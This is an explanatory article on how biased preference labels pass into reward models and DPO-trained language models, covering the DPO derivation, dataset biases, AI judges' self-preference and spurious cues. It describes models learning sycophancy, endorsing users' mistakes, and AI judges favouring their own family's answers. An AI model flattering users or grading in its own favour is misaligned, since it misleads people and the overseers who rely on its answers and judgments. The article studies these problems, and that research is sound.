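# How biased preference data shapes reward models and DPO-trained language models

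## Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between answers. When building a chatbot, this stage usually follows pretraining on a very large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. A person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training on many thousands of these comparisons shifts the model towards the kind of answer that tends to be preferred.

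Annotators often favour answers that are long, neatly formatted, confident in tone or in agreement with the user, even when these features don't make the answer better. A model trained on their choices can learn to produce more answers like these. Researchers have studied how much of this bias passes to trained models and how to remove it, mostly using open models of about 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading commercial systems.

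### From a comparison to a reward

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One answer is a single sentence: ten minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water. The other gives the same instructions but opens by praising the question, puts the steps in a bulleted list under a heading, and ends with a paragraph on choosing eggs. An annotator marks the long answer as better. The prompt, the long answer (chosen) and the short answer (rejected) make up one preference pair.

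In the textbook version, both answers come from the same fine-tuned model and a human marks which is better. Nathan Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a course on preference training that most current datasets for the method described below use labels from a strong language model instead. He adds that the two answers may come from different models, a large one for the chosen answer and a tiny one for the rejected answer.

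To learn from such pairs, one needs an assumption about how quality produces choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

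The log-odds of the preference equal the reward difference. If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. The model therefore allows for mistakes, since the weaker answer sometimes wins. But *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) notes that it treats each comparison as a "noisy but unbiased measurement" of the gap in quality, and most of the trouble comes from assuming that the measurement is unbiased.

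A reward model estimates these scores. It is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where the average runs over the dataset. If the reward model currently gives the long egg answer 1.2 and the short one 0.4, it predicts a 69% chance that the long one wins, and the loss on this pair is 0.37. Had the annotator chosen the short answer, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have pushed the two scores the other way. The loss contains the outcome of the comparison and nothing about the reason for it. Praise, bullets and the paragraph on choosing eggs all count as possible explanations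 of the win.

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. Comparisons therefore determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, a property that also makes DPO possible. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) lists this indeterminacy among the reasons why a spurious feature can be hard to tell from a relevant one.

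### Staying near the reference model

The next step is to train the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers. Simply maximising the reward would pile all the probability onto whichever answer scored highest, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from which training began:

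$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers that the policy itself writes, of the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's probability. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price of moving, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. (Not every paper writes it this way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, multiply the penalty by 1/β, and in their formulas a larger β is the stronger setting.)

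The established way to pursue this objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. RLHF works, but it takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that the objective can be solved analytically. Their method, DPO, uses that solution to train the policy directly on the preference pairs.

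### The derivation

Take a single prompt and, to keep the formulas short, leave $x$ out of them. Writing out the KL term puts everything inside one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, and since $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move into the denominator:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

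This looks almost like a KL divergence between the policy and the thing in the denominator. The denominator is the reference model with each answer reweighted by its reward, and the only obstacle is that its values do not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, the partition function $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, repairs that and leaves behind a term $-\log Z$, on which the policy has no influence. What remains is a true KL divergence, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

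$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The reward is divided by β and then exponentiated, so optimisation can enlarge a small bias, as Shapira and colleagues show in detail.

As a recipe this formula is useless, because $Z$ is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues read it backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

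$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Any policy that is optimal for some reward determines that reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. The first term, called the implicit reward, is β times the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model.

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and the sum that nobody could compute is gone. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and asking it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible yields the DPO loss, an average over all the pairs in the dataset, each with its own prompt:

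$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the score, which is what the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, means. With DPO, the policy can therefore learn directly from the labels whatever a reward model would have learned from them about praise and bullet points.

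The equivalence is exact for an ideal policy that can represent any distribution. Real networks are trained for a limited time on a limited set of answers, so they may not reach the solution derived mathematically.

### One pair, with numbers

A model's log-probability for an answer is the sum of its log-probabilities for the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose the reference model gives the long egg answer a log-probability of −150 and the short one −20, and β is 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues. The table shows the pair at the start of training and after two possible outcomes. The log-ratio is the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's, and the margin is β times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios.

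| State of the policy | Log-ratio, long (chosen) | Log-ratio, short (rejected) | Margin | Predicted chance that long wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, identical to the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Long answer up, short answer down | +6 | −4 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Both answers down | −2 | −12 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

The policy and the reference model start out identical, so the implicit rewards are zero, even though the short answer is far more probable under the reference model. In the second row, the long answer's log-probability has risen from −150 to −144 and the short answer's has fallen from −20 to −24. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected answer is preferred. That weight has dropped from 0.50 to 0.27, so the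 pair now affects training about half as much as it did at the start.

The last row has the same loss as the one above it, although the chosen answer has become less probable than it was before training. DPO constrains only the gap between the two log-ratios, not their individual values. Lambert shows this in a training run of Olmo 1B, a small open model, where the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen answers could still drift down. The lost probability has to go to answers that are neither chosen nor rejected, and these may not appear anywhere in the data.

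With a smaller β, the policy must move much further from the reference model to reach the margin implied by the same labels. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1.0 requires a gap of 10 between the log-ratios, which multiplies the odds of the long answer against the short one by about 22,000. At β = 0.5, the same margin requires a gap of 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.

If many annotators judged this pair and 73% chose the long answer, the average loss would be lowest at a margin of about 1.0. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so in practice the final margin depends on how long training runs and on similar pairs in the data.

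### Three routes from labels to a policy

The same set of marked pairs can reach a policy in three ways.

One method is the RLHF procedure already described, which fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) names PPO, which needs an additional network to estimate expected reward, and lighter methods such as GRPO, which don't. This training is online, meaning the policy keeps generating new answers as it learns, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything the annotators saw.

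A reward model can also label preference pairs for DPO. It scores a fixed collection of answers, the higher-scoring answer in each pair becomes the chosen one, and DPO trains on the result. Rafailov and colleagues did something similar in one experiment, using a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive of two continuations of a film review. According to Lambert, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models went through a DPO-like stage on data scored by a reward model.

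The shortest way is DPO on the original labels, with no reward model anywhere.

Both uses of DPO are offline training. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formally distinguishes offline training, where a fixed starting policy produces every answer and the fitted model has no influence on the data, from online training, where the policy from the previous rounds produces each round's answers. This difference matters a good deal for tracing a bias. With DPO on the original labels, the annotators' choices are the only preference signal. Putting a reward model between the labels and DPO can add new errors or smooth out some of the labels' errors. Online training adds a feedback loop, because a policy that starts writing longer answers changes which answers are scored next.

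The routes do not give equally good policies. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared ordinary DPO with an iterative version, starting both from the same data and the same Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. In each of the iterative version's three rounds, the current policy writes several answers per prompt, a separate preference model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on those. Iterative DPO produced the better policy at both sizes. This is a little puzzling, since a preference model fitted to a dataset cannot contain more information than the dataset. Zhang and colleagues think the fresh answers are part of the explanation. Their measurements suggest that the separate preference model also helped, because it ranked newly generated answers more accurately than the DPO policy's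 implicit reward did. However, their "true" preferences came from a larger reward model of the same Bradley-Terry form, which may have favoured the separate model, so the advantage could be smaller with human labels.

Lambert reaches a similar conclusion from practice. Recent open recipes such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 still use DPO, but he regards it as a way to get a solid model, not the best one.

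### What counts as bias

Most annotator errors do less damage than one might expect. Suppose a good answer should beat a weaker one 73% of the time, and a quarter of all labels are then flipped at random. The good answer still wins about 61% of the time. The margin is smaller but still favors the better answer, and more labels will give a precise estimate of it. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with 25% random label corruption still scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, which was close to its score with clean labels. Its score fell to about chance only when all the labels were random.

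A bias that annotators share becomes easier to learn as the dataset grows. Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short, and choose the long one 55% of the time. With 100 labels, the standard error is 5 percentage points, as large as the lean itself, so the lean is hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is half a point, and the lean is ten times as large. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that annotators need not influence each other for this to happen, as long as their errors go in the same direction. They suggest the strain of annotation work as a common cause but have not yet tested this hypothesis. When a single model labels the whole dataset, any bias it has is shared across all the labels.

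Ferrara and colleagues put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\delta(y)$ be 1 if an answer has some attribute, such as Markdown formatting, and 0 if it does not. An annotator with bias $\theta$ then chooses according to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2) + \theta\,[\delta(y_1) - \delta(y_2)]\big)$$

where $r^*$ is the true quality. If both answers have the attribute, or neither does, the last term vanishes. It acts only on mixed pairs, and the egg pair is one, since only the long answer uses Markdown. If the two egg answers are equally good and $\theta$ is 1, annotators will choose the formatted one 73% of the time, and the margin of 1.0 in the table above is bias from end to end.

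That "if" matters because attributes relate to quality in different ways. A first name signed at the end of an answer doesn't affect whether the answer is right, so any preference for it is bias. Formatting can be part of quality. If a user asked for a table, an answer with a table is better. Length lies in between. A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains a step that the shorter one left out. An annotator who prefers longer answers will then be right more often than not, but will still give length too much credit. The extra paragraph would have improved the egg answer if it had explained how to tell when the yolk is firm.

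Lamparth and colleagues formally define an attribute as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it, given the prompt and all the other measured features. Length often counts as relevant under this definition because it is a proxy for unmeasured content, and the result can change with the set of answers tested. For an attribute like length, bias is therefore the part of the annotators' preference that goes beyond what the attribute contributes to quality. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the size of this part cannot be determined from the labels alone.

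## Where biases in preference datasets come from and how they are measured

The labels in a preference dataset show which way its annotators lean, and the way people put the dataset together often explains why. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, break the making of a dataset into three steps, each with its own probability:

$$P(x, y_A, y_B, c) = P(x)\; P(y_A, y_B \mid x)\; P(c \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

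Someone supplies a prompt $x$, one or more models write the answers $y_A$ and $y_B$, and a labeller makes the choice $c$. The labeller's choices can bias the dataset, but so can the prompts and the answers, even when every label is sensible.

### Prompts

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, used a Llama model to sort the prompts of four open DPO datasets by task. Requests for information made up 37% to 51% of each dataset, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up 2% to 6%. A labeller has a fair reason to choose a bulleted list when the prompt asks for the steps of a procedure, but hardly any when it asks for a line of dialogue. If most prompts ask for facts and procedures, the labels record a preference for lists but contain little evidence about which prompts it shouldn't apply to.

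Agreement with the user raises the same problem, as Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) note in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. When most users in a dataset make correct claims, labellers will rightly choose answers that agree with the user, but a model may learn a general link between agreement and reward.

### Answers

Labellers can only choose between the answers in front of them. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, the features that vary within its pairs, from its expressed preferences, the features that predict the label. If the two answers in every pair share the same view, whether secular or religious, no number of labels will show which view the annotators prefer.

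Bias for or against an attribute affects only mixed pairs, where just one answer has the attribute. If a dataset of 100,000 pairs contains 2,000 mixed pairs for Markdown, only those 2,000 provide direct evidence about Markdown. If it contains none, how the model treats Markdown after training depends on its behavior before training and on what it learns about similar features.

How answers are sampled determines which features differ between the answers in a pair. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction, to start conversations that touch on values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models sampled at high temperature, which makes a model's output more random. Movva and colleagues found that these answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model prompted to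 give four answers with "diverse values", and they differ in what they recommend.

That request for diversity also had a strange effect in Community Alignment, where answers that stress environmental sustainability have a win rate 34 percentage points lower than other answers. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that the model had brought up sustainability where nobody had asked about it. When one prompt asked how a beginner could build a website, for example, the losing answer began with the environmental impact of having one. The annotators had good reason to reject that answer, and they probably didn't dislike the subject itself, since 75% of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a model trained on these pairs could learn to avoid sustainability altogether, even when a user asks about it.

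Lambert describes the practice of taking chosen answers from a large model and rejected ones from a tiny model. This carries a similar risk, because any habit peculiar to the large model ends up in the chosen answers, whether or not people prefer it.

### Labels

Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels in the same four datasets by scoring both answers with an independent reward model. The chosen answer scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the remaining pairs contain two nearly identical answers, and the reward model's scores are not a neutral standard because it also learned from preference data. The comparison shows that the labels and the reward model often disagree, but not whether the disagreement is random, which would do little harm, or favours particular features. Testing for that requires looking at what the chosen answers have in common.

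### Finding the preferences in a dataset

Most researchers start with a list of features they suspect of biasing preferences, such as length or politeness, and test each one, so they find only the biases they thought to look for. Movva and colleagues instead extract the features from the data.

It starts by turning each answer into an embedding, a vector of 1,536 numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's. The difference contains information about how the answers differ, but no single number in it means anything to a reader. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few components, makes it readable:

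$$e_A - e_B \;\approx\; \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\, d_j, \qquad \text{with about 4 of the } z_j \text{ nonzero}$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature that recurs across the dataset. The number $z_j$ is positive if answer A has more of the feature, negative if answer B has more, and zero if they don't differ. Larger sets of features mostly produced near-duplicates.

Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and uses only the description to judge which answer has more of the feature. If its judgments do not correlate reliably with $z_j$, the researchers drop the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remained.

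The last step is a logistic regression of the label on each feature:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\Delta\text{words})$$

Here Δwords is the difference in word count. Longer answers win more often in many datasets, and without this control some features are just proxies for length. With the control, the resulting figures exclude the preference for length itself.

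Movva and colleagues report each effect as the win rate of answers with more of the feature minus the win rate of answers with less. A difference of +19 points means that, between two answers of equal length, the one with more of the feature wins roughly 60% of the time.

They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding. The table gives some of the results for all but two of the datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture.

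| Dataset | Source of the labels | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to a public site for comparing models | Markdown headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
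| PRISM | Participants discussing contentious subjects | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | | Declines to give an opinion | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Practical steps, not advice on mindset | +17 | 15% |
| Community Alignment | | Stresses sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Votes on comments | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
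| Reddit | | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Annotators across the datasets tended to prefer direct answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences were specific to certain datasets, and some reversed between them. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF favoured answers that deflect unethical requests, while LMArena's voters disfavoured refusals more than any other feature. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the losing answer had usually refused a toxic request and the winning answer had complied. Movva and colleagues later relabelled such pairs. Jokes raise an answer's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. Developers often pool datasets like these for training, and a reward model trained on the pool has to average contradictory preferences or infer from the prompt which one applies.

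Even within a dataset, annotators can disagree in ways that the average doesn't show. Community Alignment's annotators strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them leaned toward paragraphs. A single reward model will favor lists for that minority as well.

The predictive power of these features is usually measured by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 over the five datasets in the table, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama. In LMArena, a handful of describable features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. In HH-RLHF, the features achieved only 30%, probably because the embeddings cover the answers without the prompt. Adding terms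 for how the prompt and answer relate improved prediction on HH-RLHF.

The regression finds correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure any feature causes a choice. Markdown might win in LMArena because better models happen to use more of it. Testing this requires pairs that differ only in formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had two people compare the same content with and without Markdown, and they chose the formatted version 57% of the time. That is close to the LMArena figure, but with only 30 pairs, the standard error is around 9 points, so the result is also compatible with no preference. Models can still learn correlations that aren't causal, and the sustainability example shows how a model can learn to avoid a feature that was never the annotators' reason for choosing.

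### Human labellers

The best-known evidence that people reward agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Sycophancy means seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistake. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected which answer people preferred, holding the others fixed. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer. The effect of matching beliefs was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

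In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who held one of them. One reply corrected the user and explained why, while the other was a persuasive agreement that the researchers had picked from 4,096 attempts using a reward model. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They could not look anything up, and the mistaken belief was not their own, so their errors came from failing to spot a well-argued falsehood, not from being flattered.

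People may judge an answer more leniently when it agrees with them personally. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use them again.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how general the preference for agreeable answers is. They took conversations in which the user makes a claim from HH-RLHF, LMArena and Community Alignment, and had a Gemini model grade every answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in LMArena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

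They call this preference weak, but ties account for part of the weakness. The two answers were equally agreeable in 40% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 70% of the Community Alignment pairs, so those pairs can't show a preference for or against agreeableness. In the other pairs, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and LMArena, a rate similar to that for Markdown, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

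Whether this counts as bias depends on whether the user was right. For valid factual claims, where agreeing is not a fault, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and LMArena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in LMArena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. LMArena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were playing the role of a user. The pattern fits the idea that people reward agreement most when an answer agrees with them, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers.

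The evidence that people prefer confident answers is weaker. HH-RLHF labellers penalised uncertainty and Reddit users favoured answers without hedging, which both suggest such a preference, but PRISM's participants gave definite opinions lower ratings. The HH-RLHF feature also combines honest doubt with dodging the question, and a labeller can reasonably object to dodging. Movva and colleagues warn that a model may learn from such pairs to avoid expressing any uncertainty, even though the labellers only wanted an answer where one was possible.

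The preference for longer answers is well established, so Movva and colleagues control for length, but not all of this preference is bias. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists verbosity among the biases that enter when developers collect data, along with sycophancy, formatting habits and prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer counts for too much. According to the textbook, verbosity and formatting are easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found similar features more often in chosen than in rejected answers in Skywork, a dataset used to train several reward models.

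All these accounts treat a labeller's taste as fairly stable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that it also shifts with the labeller's state. Someone who has spent hours on distressing material might start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from people in such a state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$, the overall probability of choosing it rises by $f\delta$. If a fifth of labels are affected and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in favour of the comforting answer.

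The judgments of labellers who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of content may also drift in the same direction. For equal groups of $n$ people whose judgments have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the effective number of independent labellers is the actual number divided by $1+(n-1)\rho$. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 labellers in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, who provide about as much information as 48 independent labellers. The correlation does not change the average shift but makes it harder to measure.

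These values are illustrative, and most of the documented evidence of strain comes from content moderation. If the proposal is right, labellers should favour answers that offer validation more strongly as their cumulative exposure grows. Outsiders cannot test this prediction because companies keep the necessary records private.

### AI labellers

A model that labels answers is usually called a judge. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge's labels as biased observations of human preference and corrects them with a small human-labelled sample.

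Soumik measured several biases separately, using pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the answer the suspected bias would favor minus the share against it, so it runs from −1 to 1. The formatting test compares a Markdown answer with the same content in plain prose, and the length test compares an answer with a padded version almost three times as long.

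| Judge | Favours Markdown | Favours the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting was the largest bias for four of the five models, while Llama was slightly more swayed by length. On the 30 pairs that people also judged, every model except GPT-4o chose Markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, while people chose it 57% of the time. On length, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short version, and when Soumik cut an answer off partway, all five judges picked the complete one at least 88% of the time. These results do not support a general claim that AI judges like long answers, and they suggest that a dataset's length bias can depend on which model labelled it.

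Soumik found almost no preference for the answer in first position, with scores of at most 0.04. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a very large one. Judges from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared every pair of answers in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the order changed. Indecision alone cannot explain that rate, because if a judge ignores order and picks a given answer with probability $p$ each time, its two verdicts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds one half.

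Differences between the tests may explain the conflict. Soumik's judges saw the same text twice and could call it a tie, whereas Awuni and colleagues used different answers from different models. Soumik's judges were also mostly stronger commercial systems. In a preference dataset, position bias is among the less harmful biases as long as the order is random, because it then favours no attribute and acts like random error. It systematically skews the labels if, for example, the larger model's answer always comes first.

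Randomizing the order of answers does not remove a judge's preference for its own model family. To separate this preference from answer quality, Awuni and colleagues compared how often different judges chose the same family's answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three, a lift of 7.6 points. All four families showed a lift, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Only checking whether each judge favors its own family over the others would have made Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the weakest. Familiarity may partly explain the preference. Each token of its own family's answers was about twice as predictable to a judge as other text, and accounting for this removed 61% of the effect.

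Other studies found similar biases, with exceptions. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers even when length was controlled for, but Llama models tended to give their own answers lower scores for faithfulness. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly more lenient towards answers from their own model family.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much apparent self-preference is ordinary error. A judge that got a question wrong is often bad at grading it too, and may vote for its own wrong answer by mistake rather than because the answer is its own. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted as self-preference only the extra votes the judge's own answer received over the replacement. On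 average, this removed about 90% of the self-preference found in earlier experiments, and roughly half the results lost statistical significance.

The comparison by Awuni and colleagues does not rule out a similar explanation, since models from one family may fail on the same questions and miss the same mistakes. The distinction matters less for someone building a preference dataset, because the labels favour that family's answers either way.

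A judge can also favour a model that is only indirectly connected to it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favour student models trained on text from a teacher model related to the judge. The average score was 2.8% when the judge and teacher came from different series within one family, 8.9% when they came from the same series, and 19.3% when the teacher was derived from the judge.

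## What reward models learn from skewed labels

A reward model learns to predict which answer the annotator chose, so any feature that helps with the prediction gains weight, even if it didn't influence the choice. *DynaCF* (2026) uses the term "shortcut learning" for cases where surface differences between the answers happen to correlate with the labels.

### How a cue gains weight

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) splits the features of an answer into core features, which determine the preference, and spurious features, which don't. A spurious feature can gain weight because chosen answers have more of it on average, or because it occurs alongside a core feature and training attributes part of the core feature's effect to it. Both causes depend only on the distribution the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't help. The analysis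 covers DPO with a simplified policy that is linear in the features, but a linear reward model has a loss of the same form.

It is easy to see how a cue can take credit even when the annotators have no bias at all. Suppose every pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, annotators always choose the correct one, and the correct answer happens to be the longer one in 60% of pairs. A reward model that could check correctness perfectly would have no use for length. But suppose it identifies the correct answer only 80% of the time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with length. The best available prediction then combines the two clues:

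$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = 1.39\,q + 0.41\,\ell$$

Here $q$ is +1 if the model's own check favours $y_1$ and −1 if it favours $y_2$, and $\ell$ is +1 if $y_1$ is longer and −1 if $y_2$ is longer. The weights are the log-odds of 80% and 60%. The reward model gives the longer answer an extra 0.41, although no annotator cared about length.

A reward model can rely on a cue more than the annotators did simply because they could check something that it can't. Mathematics may be a real example of this. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Bradley-Terry reward models struggle to learn whether a solution is correct, which takes reasoning, and rely instead on how detailed it is.

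Developers can add to this by keeping only the higher-scoring answer. If the model above scores two equally good answers, its check favours neither, and the longer one scores 0.41 higher. That margin corresponds to winning 60% of the time, but a developer who keeps the higher-scoring answer will keep the longer one every time. For the same reason, a count of how often a reward model scores the longer answer higher can look much worse than the underlying margins.

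Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier findings that the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, and that reward models trained on such data learn a strong correlation between length and reward despite this mild imbalance. They also tested how style affects their own reward model, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trained on the Skywork dataset. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark with correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. When both answers had the same style, the model scored the correct one higher 70.6% of the time. That rose to 87.6% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, and fell to 42.4%, worse than guessing, when the incorrect answer did.

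### From training labels to scores

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to trace biases like these from the training labels to the finished reward models. They studied five attributes: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

In their sample of 2,500 Skywork training pairs, when only one answer had a list structure, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one answer contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

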